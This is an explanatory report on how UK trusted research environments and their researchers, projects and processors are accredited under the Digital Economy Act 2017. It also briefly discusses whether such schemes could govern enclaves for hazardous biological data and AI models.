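# Accreditation and common standards for trusted research environments, and whether they could serve biological AI

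## What accreditation of a research environment certifies

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data. The data stay inside, and only checked results leave. The National Health Service (NHS) in England calls it a "secure data environment". Most of the data are about people, such as health records, tax returns and survey answers. But DARE UK (2024), a publicly funded programme that builds shared tools and standards for these environments, also counts data on biodiversity, critical infrastructure and national security as sensitive.

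Before TREs, a public body could release an anonymised dataset, give the confidential version to people who signed an agreement, or make researchers travel to a secure site (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, *Five Safes*, 2016). Anonymising removes detail that research often needs, and a signed agreement leaves a copy on somebody else's computer. A TRE, like a secure site, preserves the detail and keeps the data under the owner's control, but researchers can often reach it from elsewhere.

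Several people and bodies must give approval before a researcher sees any data. In the United Kingdom, some of these approvals are made under the Digital Economy Act 2017, while others come from outside auditors or from an operator's assessment of itself. Each approval certifies something much narrower than the overall safety that the term "accredited environment" suggests, as the course of a single project shows.

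### One project, from application to result

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's national statistical institute, runs a TRE called the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026. To start a project, a team submits an application that sets out its research aims, its methods and every dataset it wants, including any it hopes to bring in from outside. Each team names a project coordinator. According to ONS, the coordinator leads on governance and must keep the team within its access conditions, report membership changes before they happen and answer audit requests. Every researcher also needs personal accreditation.

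ONS then checks that the application is complete and feasible, and the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics. The owners of the datasets decide whether to allow the proposed use, which can take several weeks or longer. Finally, the UK Statistics Authority accredits the project on behalf of its Research Accreditation Panel, which it set up to oversee such decisions. Research that carries extra risk may go to the Panel itself or to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Committee. In the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days from submission to approval, or 33 excluding the time researchers spent on it.

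An accredited processor, an organisation that the Authority has approved under the Act to prepare, hold or provide access to data, prepares the data for research. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act* page, the processor must de-identify the data before any researcher sees them. De-identifying removes names and other direct identifiers but does not make the data anonymous, since a detailed record can still point to one person. ONS is an accredited processor, so its staff create the project space and put the approved datasets into it. The median wait for this was 17 working days, but a few very long waits raised the mean to 33.

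Researchers log in to do their analysis from a place that ONS has approved. Each data owner sets an access level for its dataset, and a project takes the strictest level among its datasets. At the strictest level, researchers have to book a seat in an ONS safe room or in a secure booth or desk at a university. Looser levels allow them to work from the office or from home if their employer has an agreement with ONS that covers its buildings and network. ONS never allows access from outside the UK. It also bans phones during a session, except to receive login codes, and monitors use continuously. ONS is responsible for the system, and researchers are responsible for what they do in it.

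A team that wants to take out a table, chart or draft paper submits a request. ONS officers check that every requested output fits the project's aims and protects the people in the data, according to *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) by ADR UK, which works with ONS on research access to administrative data. A typical problem is a table cell that covers so few people that a reader could work out who they are. DARE UK describes "four-eyes checking" as good practice, in which two people examine an output one after the other so that the second can catch what the first missed. Researchers are supposed to use methods that produce safe outputs, but under the Act the processor must ensure that anything they keep or publish has gone through disclosure control.

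ONS lets researchers use machine learning inside its service if the results are ordinary static outputs such as tables or code, but they can neither export nor import a model file. Nobody can read a trained model the way they can read a table, and the model may retain traces of the records used to train it. DARE UK reported in 2024 that TREs in general lacked mature processes for establishing that a model was safe to release.

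Health research follows much the same sequence under other names. Our Future Health, a programme that gathers health information from volunteers, describes its version in *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers' data safe* (2026). An Access Team vets researchers, their organisations and the countries they work in. An independent Access Board, which includes members of the public and volunteers, approves each study, and a legal contract sets the terms. "Airlock" reviewers then examine every file a researcher wants to export. The programme's chief technology officer concedes that manual review frustrates researchers, but calls it the safest method for now.

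SATRE, an open specification that operators can use to assess their own environments, requires them to get the data controller's agreement before giving anyone access to a dataset. The controller is the organisation that decides how and why the data are used, and it can delegate its authority to approve access. Accreditation does not by itself oblige a controller to share data.

### The Five Safes

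British TREs describe these controls with a framework called the Five Safes, which sorts them into five headings, each with a question attached:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the researchers be trusted to use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves disclose?
- Safe outputs: could the published results identify anyone?

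Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace the framework to the beginning of 2003, when the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. The proposal had four headings, and "safe data" was added a few years later so that the framework could also describe datasets that ONS released to the public. For about a decade it was called the "ONS security model" or, after the laboratory, the "VML security model". A New Zealand researcher suggested the present name.

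The word "safe" is misleading because each heading is a scale. Desai and colleagues call safety here "a measure, not a state", and an access system may score low on one heading if it scores high enough on others. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three ways of giving access to the same dataset.

| Form of access | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Very high: full anonymisation |
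| Download under licence | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | No control | High: little geographical detail, for example |
| Secure research facility | High: human review of the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: manual review of all outputs | Minimal: de-identification only |

The bottom row describes a TRE, which can hold very revealing data because all the controls around the data are strict. DARE UK describes the same trade-off using levers, where tightening one may allow another to be relaxed at the same overall level of risk.

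The five headings can't be measured in a common unit, though. A designer can consider each one separately by assuming that the others will be in order, but then has to put all five together and check whether the assumptions hold. Green and Ritchie point out that the headings affect one another. How likely a user is to make a mistake depends on the computer system, and how well the system's controls work depends on what the user has learned. So somebody has to judge whether an extra day of training makes up for a weaker login, because nobody can calculate it.

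Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) criticise this looseness in *Not fit for Purpose*, objecting that agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK adopted the Five Safes as policy, or wrote it into legislation, with little legal or technical analysis. Green and Ritchie reply that these critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard, which it was never meant to be. That is a fair answer on the meaning of the word, but Green and Ritchie also concede that the framework is an empty structure and that using it guarantees nothing about competence. An operator could address all five headings and handle each one badly. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", and they call the phrase meaningless.

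Green and Ritchie argue that where the law cannot list every permitted act, it can set goals and have someone check in advance that the people, systems and procedures are fit to meet them. Accreditation is meant to provide that check. An accrediting body asks the framework's questions and decides which answers are good enough.

### What an approval covers

An approval can attach to a person, a project, an operator or a technical system, and approval of one says little about the rest.

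To gain full accreditation through ONS, a researcher needs a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience. The applicant must also take a training course, pass a test and sign a declaration to protect confidentiality. Accreditation lasts five years. It is evidence of competence and of a commitment to confidentiality, but the holder cannot access any dataset until they join an approved project. Project approval covers one stated purpose and a given set of data, and a team that wants to change the purpose must seek approval again.

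An assessor can approve an operator, based on whether the organisation has the staff, procedures and management to look after data, or a technical system, based on how a particular environment is set up. SATRE has requirements for both. It requires operators to keep training records and assign responsibility for risk, but also to stop users copying data out through the clipboard and to ask for a second proof of identity at login. A well-run organisation can still configure one of its systems badly, so it matters which of the two an assessor looked at.

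"Accreditation" can mean approving an organisation directly or approving the body that assesses it. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government appointed as the national accreditation body, uses the word only in the second sense. In the system described in UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification*, a certification body audits an organisation against a published standard, and UKAS accredits the certification body. An audited company therefore holds a certificate but is not itself accredited. The law in Great Britain defines accreditation in the same way for product testing and similar work. In research data, however, the UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers, projects and processors directly.

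Statutory accreditation in this second sense is a permission. An authorised body finds that a person, project or organisation meets criteria approved by Parliament, and the holder may then take part in a kind of data sharing the Act allows. Accreditation doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, and a data owner can still refuse to share data.

In certification, an independent auditor states that an organisation's systems meet a standard such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. This does not give the organisation permission to do anything, and it applies only within its stated scope. UKAS says its own accreditations are limited in the same way, giving the example of a laboratory approved to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, which is not thereby approved to test other samples or to look for anything else in saliva. A data owner who reads "ISO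 27001 certified" on an operator's website still needs to find out whether the certificate covers the research environment or some other part of the organisation.

In a SATRE self-assessment, the operator scores its environment 0, 1 or 2 on each requirement, and a single 0 on a mandatory requirement means that the environment does not comply. No outside body grants formal accreditation against the specification. The self-assessment produces a list of weaknesses, and outsiders can challenge the results if the operator publishes them. Its value to anyone else depends on the operator's candour. Still, the Department for Business and Trade's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) explicitly does not rank independent assessment above assessment by an interested party. It favours the lightest procedure that gives the confidence required, which for a low-risk system may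 well be a self-assessment.

Operators of British TREs often need several of these at once. *Aligning TRE Assurance Frameworks in the UK* (Johnston, Sheane and colleagues, 2026) describes an "unclear assurance landscape" of overlapping schemes, each with its own language and level of detail. Operators have to produce evidence of the same controls repeatedly, and data controllers struggle to judge whether one scheme is equivalent to another. So the UK does not yet have a single approval that everyone accepts, even for the data these schemes were built for.

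### Biological AI enclaves

Some biosecurity researchers now want comparable environments for biological data. AI models trained on such data are improving quickly, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists are also combining them with general-purpose reasoning models and agents. What a biological model can do depends heavily on its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that, for this reason, more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to develop biological weapons. The same paper proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels.

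Most biological data would stay open under this scheme. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, estimates that only the data connecting pathogen sequences to dangerous properties, about 1 per cent of the total, would need extra restrictions. It names trusted research environments as a way for scientists to run code on such data without receiving them.

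A biological AI enclave is a secure environment of this kind, where people use hazardous biological data or AI models that the operator does not release to them. TREs developed around the risk that someone could identify a patient in the data and learn a diagnosis, which can harm that patient. Hazardous biological data and models pose a different risk, because they can help someone harm others without identifying anybody.

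An enclave would need the same things as a TRE: vetted users, projects with a legitimate purpose, a competent operator, a secure system and a check on what leaves. The UK already has schemes for approving most of these. Could a shared approval system built on those schemes also serve enclaves, so that each new one need not vet its operators and users from scratch?

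## Accredited researchers and projects under the Digital Economy Act

The status of accredited researcher grew out of an older, narrower status. Section 39 of the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* bars anyone from disclosing personal information that the Statistics Board holds, except in listed cases. The Board governs the UK Statistics Authority, and ONS is the Authority's executive office, so in practice the section protects ONS's records.

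One listed case is disclosure to an "approved researcher", someone the Board has granted access for statistical research. The Board must consider whether each applicant is a fit and proper person and why they want the data. The applicant must first sign a declaration that they understand the confidentiality rules. An approved researcher who unlawfully passes the information on faces up to two years in prison.

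This gateway covers only data held by ONS. A researcher who wanted to link school records to tax records needed another legal basis for each department's data, and those bases varied. The Royal Statistical Society's *Response to government consultation on Digital Economy Act 2017* cited a 2014 Law Commission report that found the law on data sharing between public bodies complicated. Part 5, Chapter 5 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 gave public authorities across the UK a common power to share data for research. It also extended accreditation beyond researchers to projects and everyone who prepares the data.

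### The power to disclose

Section 64 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets a public authority disclose information that it holds in connection with its functions to another person for research. If the information is personal, the disclosure must meet six conditions:

1. If the information identifies someone, a processor or the authority first alters it so that it does not specify who the person is and nobody is reasonably likely to deduce it, even by combining the information with other sources.
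2. Everyone involved in that processing takes reasonable steps to minimise accidental disclosure of identities and to prevent deliberate disclosure.
3. The authority, or someone who processed the information, makes the disclosure.
4. The UK Statistics Authority has accredited the research.
5. The UK Statistics Authority has accredited everyone who processes, receives or uses the information.
6. Everyone who discloses or processes the information has regard to a statutory code of practice.

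"Personal information" here includes information about a company. The six conditions do not apply to information that relates to neither a person nor a company, so a public authority could disclose a pathogen's genome sequence for research under section 64 without anyone being accredited.

A disclosure that meets the conditions does not breach a duty of confidence or most other restrictions on sharing. It must still comply with data protection law and parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The authority and the processor may charge for their work, but a public authority may not charge more than the work cost.

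The Act does not require any public authority to share data. HMRC, the UK tax authority, tells its staff in the manual page *IDG55450* that even where the gateway exists, they need to consider the cost and check that the disclosure complies with data protection law. The power also covers only data held by the public sector. ADR UK's *The legal framework for accessing data* (2023) confirms that researchers cannot use the Act to get data from companies and charities, which hold a good deal of useful data.

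### Health and adult social care data

Two provisions exclude most hospital and GP records. Under section 73, a body whose only functions are health services or adult social care does not count as a public authority, so it cannot use the power. A body with wider functions, such as a council that runs both social care and schools, can use it, but section 65 does not let it disclose anything it holds in connection with its health or care work.

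The consultation version of the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) had a footnote excluding every public authority with health or care functions, which would have ruled out the council's school records too. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that section 65 excludes the data rather than the body holding it, and asked the Authority to explain this in the main text. The Authority corrected the wording but left it in a footnote.

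Some health information remains available because other bodies hold it. ADR UK gives the example of birth, stillbirth and death registrations, including causes of death, and notes that schools, prisons and the police may also hold health data. For the health service's own records, researchers need patients' consent or another legal route, such as the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002. ADR UK also reports that regulations made in 2018 brought data from certain Welsh health bodies within the Act. Sections 65 and 73 contain no exception for Wales, so a researcher who wanted to rely on those regulations would need to check which power they extend.

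Paul Boyle, who chairs the Research Accreditation Panel, wants Parliament to change the law. In a 2025 UK Statistics Authority article, *Research Accreditation Panel five years delivering research*, he promised that the Panel would keep arguing for this and would meanwhile recommend an efficient way to handle health projects that fall outside the Act.

### Offences and penalties

Chapter 5 makes it a crime to pass on information about an identifiable person, except in certain cases. Under section 66 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, someone who receives personal information for research may share it only with others carrying out that research, or with a peer reviewer whom the Authority has accredited. The ban covers any information that could identify a person, either on its own or combined with other published material. There are exceptions for court orders, criminal investigations, whistleblowing,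 public-interest journalism and a few other cases.

A person commits the offence if they know that the disclosure breaks the rule or are reckless about whether it does. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine or both.

Sections 67 to 69 set stricter rules for tax data. They have no exceptions for journalism or whistleblowing. A recipient may share the information for the research or its review, but needs the tax authority's consent to pass it on for any other purpose. A prosecutor does not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, but the accused has a defence if they prove they reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The two-year maximum applies to data from the Welsh and Scottish tax authorities, while offences involving HMRC data carry the penalties in HMRC's 2005 Act.

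Chapter 5 does not make it a crime to run an unapproved analysis, or to identify a neighbour from the data and tell no one. Data protection law may apply to both, and the Authority can withdraw accreditation for either. The Chapter 5 offences also do not cover information that relates to no person or company, however dangerous its release might be.

### The code of practice and the 2017 consultation

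The Act required the Authority to write a code of practice and publish criteria for accreditation. The Authority put both in one document, the *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018), which Parliament approved in July 2018. The code has seven principles: confidentiality, transparency, ethics and the law, public interest, proportionality, accreditation, and retention and onward disclosure.

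Several of these principles add practical duties to the six statutory conditions. Under the proportionality principle, researchers should first check whether a less burdensome source would meet their needs. Under the accreditation principle, the project and everyone on it must stay accredited as long as anyone is using the data. An outside organisation that links or de-identifies records for a public authority may keep the identifiable versions only for a limited time.

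People who use the power must "have regard to" the code, a weaker duty than obeying it. The Act requires the Authority to include ignoring the code among its published grounds for withdrawing accreditation, but ignoring it isn't an offence.

The government consulted on a draft in the autumn of 2017. The Royal Statistical Society called it "generally clear" but listed many passages it found unclear. It asked whether "processors" meant organisations or the individuals working in them, what the "highest ethical standards" were, who would pay for researchers' training, and to whom a rejected applicant could appeal. The Society also observed that processors' policies on matters such as data breaches could "say nothing", because the draft required processors to have these policies without setting a standard for them.

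The government replied in March 2018. Nine of the 12 people and organisations that commented on the research code had found it clear and three had not, according to the Cabinet Office's *Digital Economy Act, Part 5* (2018). The government accepted some of the Society's points. The final text specifies that "processor" covers both the organisation and its staff, and it gives the principles of the National Statistician's data ethics committee as an example of suitable ethical standards. It also names the UK Statistics Authority as the body that hears appeals, so the Authority reviews its own refusals.

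The final criteria leave other points unresolved, including who pays for training and when the Authority should suspend an accreditation rather than withdraw it. The Cabinet Office responded to general requests for more detail by saying that the code should stay "principle-based", with operational guidance published separately. The Society had also warned that leaving out health data would put researchers through duplicate procedures. The Cabinet Office replied that the footnote made the exclusion clear, but did not address the duplication.

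### How a researcher becomes accredited

The 2018 criteria apply to anyone who wants to use data under the 2017 Act, and the Authority now also uses them for the older 2007 gateway. An applicant first shows that they have a numerate degree or three years of quantitative research experience. The Authority takes steps to verify the applicant's identity and invites them to mention anything that might count for or against them.

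The criteria also require applicants to take any training the Authority specifies, but they do not mention a test. ONS adds the test through a course that ADR UK's *Accredited researcher with an approved project* (2024) identifies as Safe Researcher Training. The course is meant to cover safe data handling and the rules for keeping identities out of results.

The applicant then signs a declaration that they understand their responsibilities and will protect confidentiality. They must also agree to appear on a public register, unless the UK Statistics Authority accepts exceptional reasons to leave them off. The Authority's *Public Registers* page lists the researchers. It also lists the projects, with the people on each one, the protected data they use and the environment they use it in.

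Accreditation lasts five years by default, after which the researcher must renew it. Someone still working towards the required skills can get provisional accreditation if a fully accredited researcher agrees to direct, supervise and take responsibility for all their work. A peer reviewer who needs to see the data must meet the full criteria.

The Authority can suspend or withdraw accredited status on many grounds, including dishonesty in the application, breaking the terms of a data access agreement, a relevant criminal conviction, skipping required training, carelessly letting an unaccredited person see identifiable data, and bringing the scheme into disrepute. The Authority may tell accredited processors whom it has suspended or removed, but the criteria do not require it to.

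Full accreditation means that, when the Authority granted it, the person had a suitable degree or enough research experience, had completed the required training and had signed a promise of confidentiality. While it stands, it also means that the Authority has not found cause to suspend or remove it. The criteria require no criminal record check, security vetting or references, so accreditation is not evidence that anyone has looked into the person's character, finances, associations or motives. Provisional accreditation shows less about the person, because the supervisor provides part of the competence.

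It is a little surprising that the scheme doesn't check researchers' character, because the 2007 Act, from which it came, obliges the Board to consider whether a researcher is a fit and proper person. In the 2017 Act, Parliament required a fit-and-proper condition only for processors, and the published criteria for researchers don't contain one. Under the criteria, a processor's staff should also hold security clearance appropriate to the data they handle, but researchers don't need it. This difference may be reasonable for a statistical service, since researchers see only de-identified records inside a monitored system, while staff may see the originals.

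### How a project becomes accredited

To have a project accredited, the team applies through the environment where it wants to work, and its application has to meet six criteria.

The project must comply with UK law, and its primary purpose must be to serve the public interest. The 2018 criteria list six ways of doing so:

- giving evidence for public policy
- giving evidence for the delivery of public services
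- giving evidence for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the UK's economy, society or quality of life
- checking or challenging existing research
- significantly extending understanding of social or economic trends
- improving the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research

The research team must also satisfy the Authority on ethics. Depending on the project, the Authority may ask for evidence that the team has considered consent, public opinion and the risks of new technology. The team must explain how it will deal with any ethical concerns already raised.

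Boyle says the Panel reviews feasibility, but the criteria have no separate heading for it. The nearest criterion is that the data must suit the proposed research and must not exceed what the project needs. A team that asks for individual earnings records to answer a question about regional averages would have trouble showing that it needs that much detail.

The application must name every researcher who will see the data, and all of them need full or provisional accreditation before they do.

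Finally, the team must make all results openly available, in a form likely to be permanent, and acknowledge the public authority that supplied the data. The Authority does allow "exploratory" projects, which cannot publish outputs, but demand for them has been low. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), members thought this suggested that such projects were unnecessary, though they worried that some early-stage work might lose its only route to the data.

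The team must renew a project's accreditation at least every five years. The Authority can suspend or withdraw it if the work departs from the code, loses its ethical approval or no longer serves the public interest. It can also do so if someone has reported a data breach in the project to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. A project can continue after losing one researcher, but people can use the data only while both they and the project are accredited.

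### The Research Accreditation Panel

The Act gives the Statistics Board the power to accredit. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference* (2024) give the Panel independent oversight of how both the 2017 power and the 2007 gateway operate. The Panel took over the 2007 gateway in September 2021.

The Royal Statistical Society's *UKSA seeks Research Accreditation Panel members* (2018) reported that, when recruiting the first members, the Authority planned for a majority of independent members and sought both experts and lay people. The rest come from government departments and the devolved administrations, and some work for bodies that supply or use the data. The attendance list in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) includes five independent members besides Boyle, vice-chancellor of Swansea University.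 It also includes officials from HMRC, NHS England, ONS, ADR UK and the environment department.

In its early years, the Panel could approve an application by correspondence only if enough members replied to make up the quorum for a meeting, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *RAP Terms of Reference* (2020). The Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* now describes a lighter procedure, in which three members, at least one of them independent, consider each application.

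Practice has moved further than that guidance suggests. Boyle explains that the Panel's secretariat, made up of Authority staff, now uses a "project accreditation tool" to approve simpler, low-risk projects on its own. In 2025 it approved 55 per cent of projects this way. A subset of suitably qualified members assessed the other 45 per cent, which included requests to link datasets for the first time. So no independent member reviews most applications before they are approved. The data owner must also agree to the use, but the Panel now provides independence largely by overseeing the procedure.

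### Numbers, delays and proposed changes

By July 2026 the UK Statistics Authority had accredited more than 6,400 researchers, 12 processing environments and nearly 1,300 projects under the Act, according to its consultation page *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). Boyle's count of projects a year earlier was already higher, at more than 1,300, possibly because only one of the totals includes projects approved under the 2007 Act. The scheme has still grown quickly. Five years after Parliament passed the law, the Authority's *The DEA data capability framework is changing* reported just over 489 accredited projects.

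The Panel's own reviews have become much faster. In 2021, when every project went through the same process, they took an average of 19 working days. In 2025 they took an average of 1.75 working days, with approvals by the secretariat averaging 0.63 days and those by Panel members 3.1.

Researchers wait much longer than that. At ONS the median application takes several weeks, excluding the time researchers themselves spend on it. The ONS figure is a median from one environment and the Panel's figures are averages across all of them, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. Most of the waiting happens in other steps, such as the ethics assessment and the data owner's decision.

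Complaints about access have continued. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the Authority's regulatory arm, considers UK public data under-used, and a review by the health researcher Cathie Sudlow recommended ways around the barriers that delay health data research. Boyle agreed with the regulator but said the Panel's review was only one part of the process. He promised to have environments report their turnaround times regularly, to cut duplicate questions from the application and to build the ethics review into the same form. He also wants more research programmes to be accredited as a whole, so that teams don't have to apply again for each hypothesis.

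The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025) record that the Panel had already asked assessors to collect standardised figures on how long environments take. The Panel still had to ask for these figures several years into the scheme, which suggests that nobody had a consistent picture of where the delays arose.

The Authority reviewed its criteria in 2025 and consulted on a new version from 31 July to 23 October 2026. The draft, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), would change several rules for researchers and projects.

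| Requirement | Criteria approved in 2018 | Draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Significant share of mathematics or statistics | Relevant training in analysis or research methods, including mixed methods |
| Experience instead of a degree | Three years of quantitative research | Two years of applied research |
| Training | Whatever the Authority requires | Compulsory for all; failing it is a ground for suspension or withdrawal |
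| Declaration | Signed on application | Signed on application; the Authority may ask for it again |
| Publication of results | All results, openly available | Openly available within a reasonable time, with delays or omissions in exceptional cases |

The first two changes would lower the technical requirements and admit more social scientists who don't work mainly with numbers. The draft would also make everyone take the training, but this compensates only slightly because ONS already requires it. The draft still contains no fit-and-proper test for researchers.

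The change to publication could matter more for sensitive work. The 2018 criteria require a team to publish all its results, with no stated exception. Under the draft, the Authority could let a team leave out details whose release would "jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest", provided the reason goes on a public register. The draft gives no examples of such details.

At the start of December 2026, the UK Statistics Authority still listed the 2018 criteria as the ones in use.

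## Accredited processors under the Digital Economy Act

A researcher with an accredited project still needs an accredited processor to prepare the data and provide somewhere to analyse them. The UK Statistics Authority can accredit a processor for "preparation" (linking, matching, curating and de-identifying records) or for "provision" (storing the de-identified records and giving researchers access to them). Storage and access count as one function, so no organisation holds accreditation for storage alone.

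An organisation can hold both accreditations, but it must keep the two kinds of work strictly separate. Organisations can also divide the work between them. Three organisations run the Scottish National Safe Haven, a TRE. The Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre and National Records of Scotland prepare the data, and the electronic Data Research and Innovation Service gives researchers access.

### What an applicant must show

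The Act requires a processor to be "a fit and proper person". Under the 2018 criteria, the UK Statistics Authority judges this from the applicant's skills, experience, infrastructure and policies, and from its record of obeying the law. The Authority also considers the staff who would do the work, and the applicant must volunteer anything that might affect its decision.

A processor must also be subject to UK law, meet government security standards suited to the sensitivity of its data, and agree to audits. It needs policies on secure environments, major incidents, de-identification, confidentiality breaches, and data retention and destruction. If it later wants to handle more sensitive data than its accreditation allows, it must show that it meets the extra security requirements.

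The Authority has turned these conditions into specific requirements, called "controls", and applicants must provide evidence that they meet each one. There are two sets: security controls, which cover protecting data, and capability controls, which cover running a research service.

### Security controls

The security controls follow international information security standards, with additions for the Act, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017 Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2024). Every applicant must address all the controls, whichever function it applies for. An existing ISO 27001 certificate makes the evidence easier to assemble but does not exempt the applicant, because the certificate may have a different scope.

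The controls run in lettered groups from A to O. The Scottish National Safe Haven's self-assessment, SATRE's *National Safe Haven* (2026), quotes many of them along with the evidence that assessors want. The main groups are:

| Group | Subject | Examples of what the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| A | The applicant | Fitness to process data; processing subject to UK legislation |
| B | Security policies | Approval by senior managers; regular reviews |
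| C | Responsibility and risk | Job descriptions; minutes of a security steering group; risk registers |
| D | Staff | Background checks or vetting before employment; disciplinary procedures |
| E | Equipment, software and data | Inventories; rules for removable media; certificates of disposal |
| F | Access rights | Regular access reviews; removal of leavers' access |
| I | Monitoring and networks | Logs of user activity; firewalls |
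| J | Transfers | Agreements with outside parties on secure transfer |
| K | Ageing software | Plans for replacing systems that are near the end of their life |
| L | Suppliers | Contracts that include security terms and allow audits |
| M | Incidents | Logs of incidents and near misses; lessons learned |
| O | Compliance and audit | Internal and external security reviews |

One of the controls on jurisdiction used to require a guarantee that all processing took place in the UK. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes* (2023) record that in September 2023 the panel agreed to replace this with confirmation that all processing was subject to UK legislation. Members confirmed that statistical data in the cloud would stay on UK servers, but the control no longer required it. The 2026 draft criteria would restore the earlier requirement.

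### Capability controls

The UK Statistics Authority's *Data Capability Guidance* (2022) lists 29 capability controls in five areas, although its introduction gives the number as 30. Some apply only to preparation or only to provision, and a few are optional.

Area C.1 covers research governance. A processor that gives access to data must keep a record of every project and the conditions of its accreditation. It must watch for research that departs from those conditions and make sure someone has assessed each project's ethics.

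Area C.2, the largest, covers the data. The processor must be able to link every dataset to its legal agreement, give each project only the data it needs, and check outputs for anything that could identify a person. A processor that prepares data must also show that its de-identification meets the Act's standard. The processor needs a procedure for investigating a researcher's report that a dataset still identifies people, and this may include suspending access.

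C.3 has a single control, which requires staff to have suitable skills, security clearance and training for each function. Under C.4, the processor must tell researchers how the service works and how long each step takes, document every dataset and keep records of its users. Under C.5, it must report to the Authority on its performance, its researchers, changes to projects, and breaches and near misses.

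The guidance's examples of major incidents include a researcher copying information onto a notepad, trying to re-identify someone or publishing results outside the project's scope. Out-of-scope analysis is a minor incident if nobody releases it. A near miss is an incident that the processor avoided by chance rather than through an established control. The Authority doesn't treat a record with no incidents as a sign of maturity, because it expects a processor that struggles to notice minor incidents to be poorly prepared for a serious one.

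### One control, from requirement to score

Control C.1.2 requires a processor to monitor research in its environment and report any significant departure from a project's accredited terms. Suppose a team approved to study how schooling affects earnings starts using the same records to rank individual schools. Ordinary output checking might miss this because the rankings might not identify any pupil, so the processor also has to check the project itself.

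The applicant writes a statement on the control and attaches evidence, as the UK Statistics Authority's *DEA Data Capability Accreditation Application form guidance* (2022) explains. For C.1.2, the evidence should include:

- a process for checking whether projects are within scope and escalating problems
- results of sample audits of projects
- guidance or training on what counts as out of scope, for both researchers and staff
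- records of past incidents and of requests to change a project's scope, with the Authority's decisions

An assessor then grades the control as Minimal, Partial, Capable, Maturing or Mature. The grade depends on whether the control covers all the processor's relevant work, whether the processor tests it, how good the evidence is, and how far managers use the resulting information. Assessors also consider whether staff understand the control's purpose and whether the processor tries to anticipate problems.

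A processor that checks all its projects, audits a sample and documents what it finds could earn a grade of Capable for C.1.2 without testing whether those checks catch out-of-scope work. Occasional tests could raise the grade to Maturing. For Mature, the processor would need to test consistently and use past incidents to predict which projects are likely to go out of scope. If it had a process on paper but little evidence of using it, the grade would probably be Partial.

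The assessors combine the grades into a weighted average, giving more weight to controls that bring large benefits or whose absence would create high risk, and round it to get an overall grade. To pass, a processor needs at least Capable on every applicable control and on the weighted average, though meeting the first condition guarantees the second. A Partial for C.1.2 would therefore cause an application to fail, whatever its other grades. The average affects only the published grade and how often the assessors return.

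### Assessment and review

The applicant submits its evidence in a prescribed folder structure, and the UK Statistics Authority returns packs that don't follow it. One assessor handles security and another handles capability. After reading the documents, they may visit the site to tour the facilities, interview staff and inspect records. Under the main procedure in the guidance, the assessor decides whether to audit the site, but the Authority's register page, *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*, describes a visit as part of every assessment.

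The Panel makes the decision on the assessors' advice and can attach conditions. In September 2025 it agreed to accredit the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre on condition that the centre first introduced geolocation monitoring, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025). The register dates the accreditation from 30 March 2026.

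Accreditation normally lasts up to five years. Assessors review security annually, checking different controls each time so that they cover them all within the five years. They review capability every year for processors graded Capable, every two years for those graded Maturing and every three years for those graded Mature. A serious incident or a major change to systems can trigger an extra review, and assessors can run an ad hoc audit if they have reasonable doubts about particular controls. A new organisation with all its security controls in place can get provisional accreditation for capability while it gathers the remaining evidence, which it should have within six months.

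These triggers work only if the Authority hears about incidents and changes. In March 2025 the Panel questioned whether anyone was telling it about new technology in accredited environments. It later approved a formal procedure for reporting incidents and major changes, to start on 1 December 2025. The security assessor who proposed the procedure preferred prompt reporting over a fixed deadline.

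The Authority can suspend or withdraw accreditation if a processor breaks data protection law, obstructs an audit, overcharges or stops providing its service. A processor has 28 working days to appeal, but according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), an appeal can succeed only on the grounds of procedural failings. Those hearing the appeal include the Panel's own chair and the chief security officer of ONS.

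A data owner who wants more assurance can ask for the assessment report, which grades each control. The owner can see the underlying evidence only with the Panel's approval and with the assessors present, because the Authority does not hand over the evidence pack. Data owners can therefore examine one assessment in some detail and rely on it, instead of each repeating it.

### The processors on the register

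In August 2026 the UK Statistics Authority listed 13 accredited processors, one more than its consultation page had counted a month earlier.

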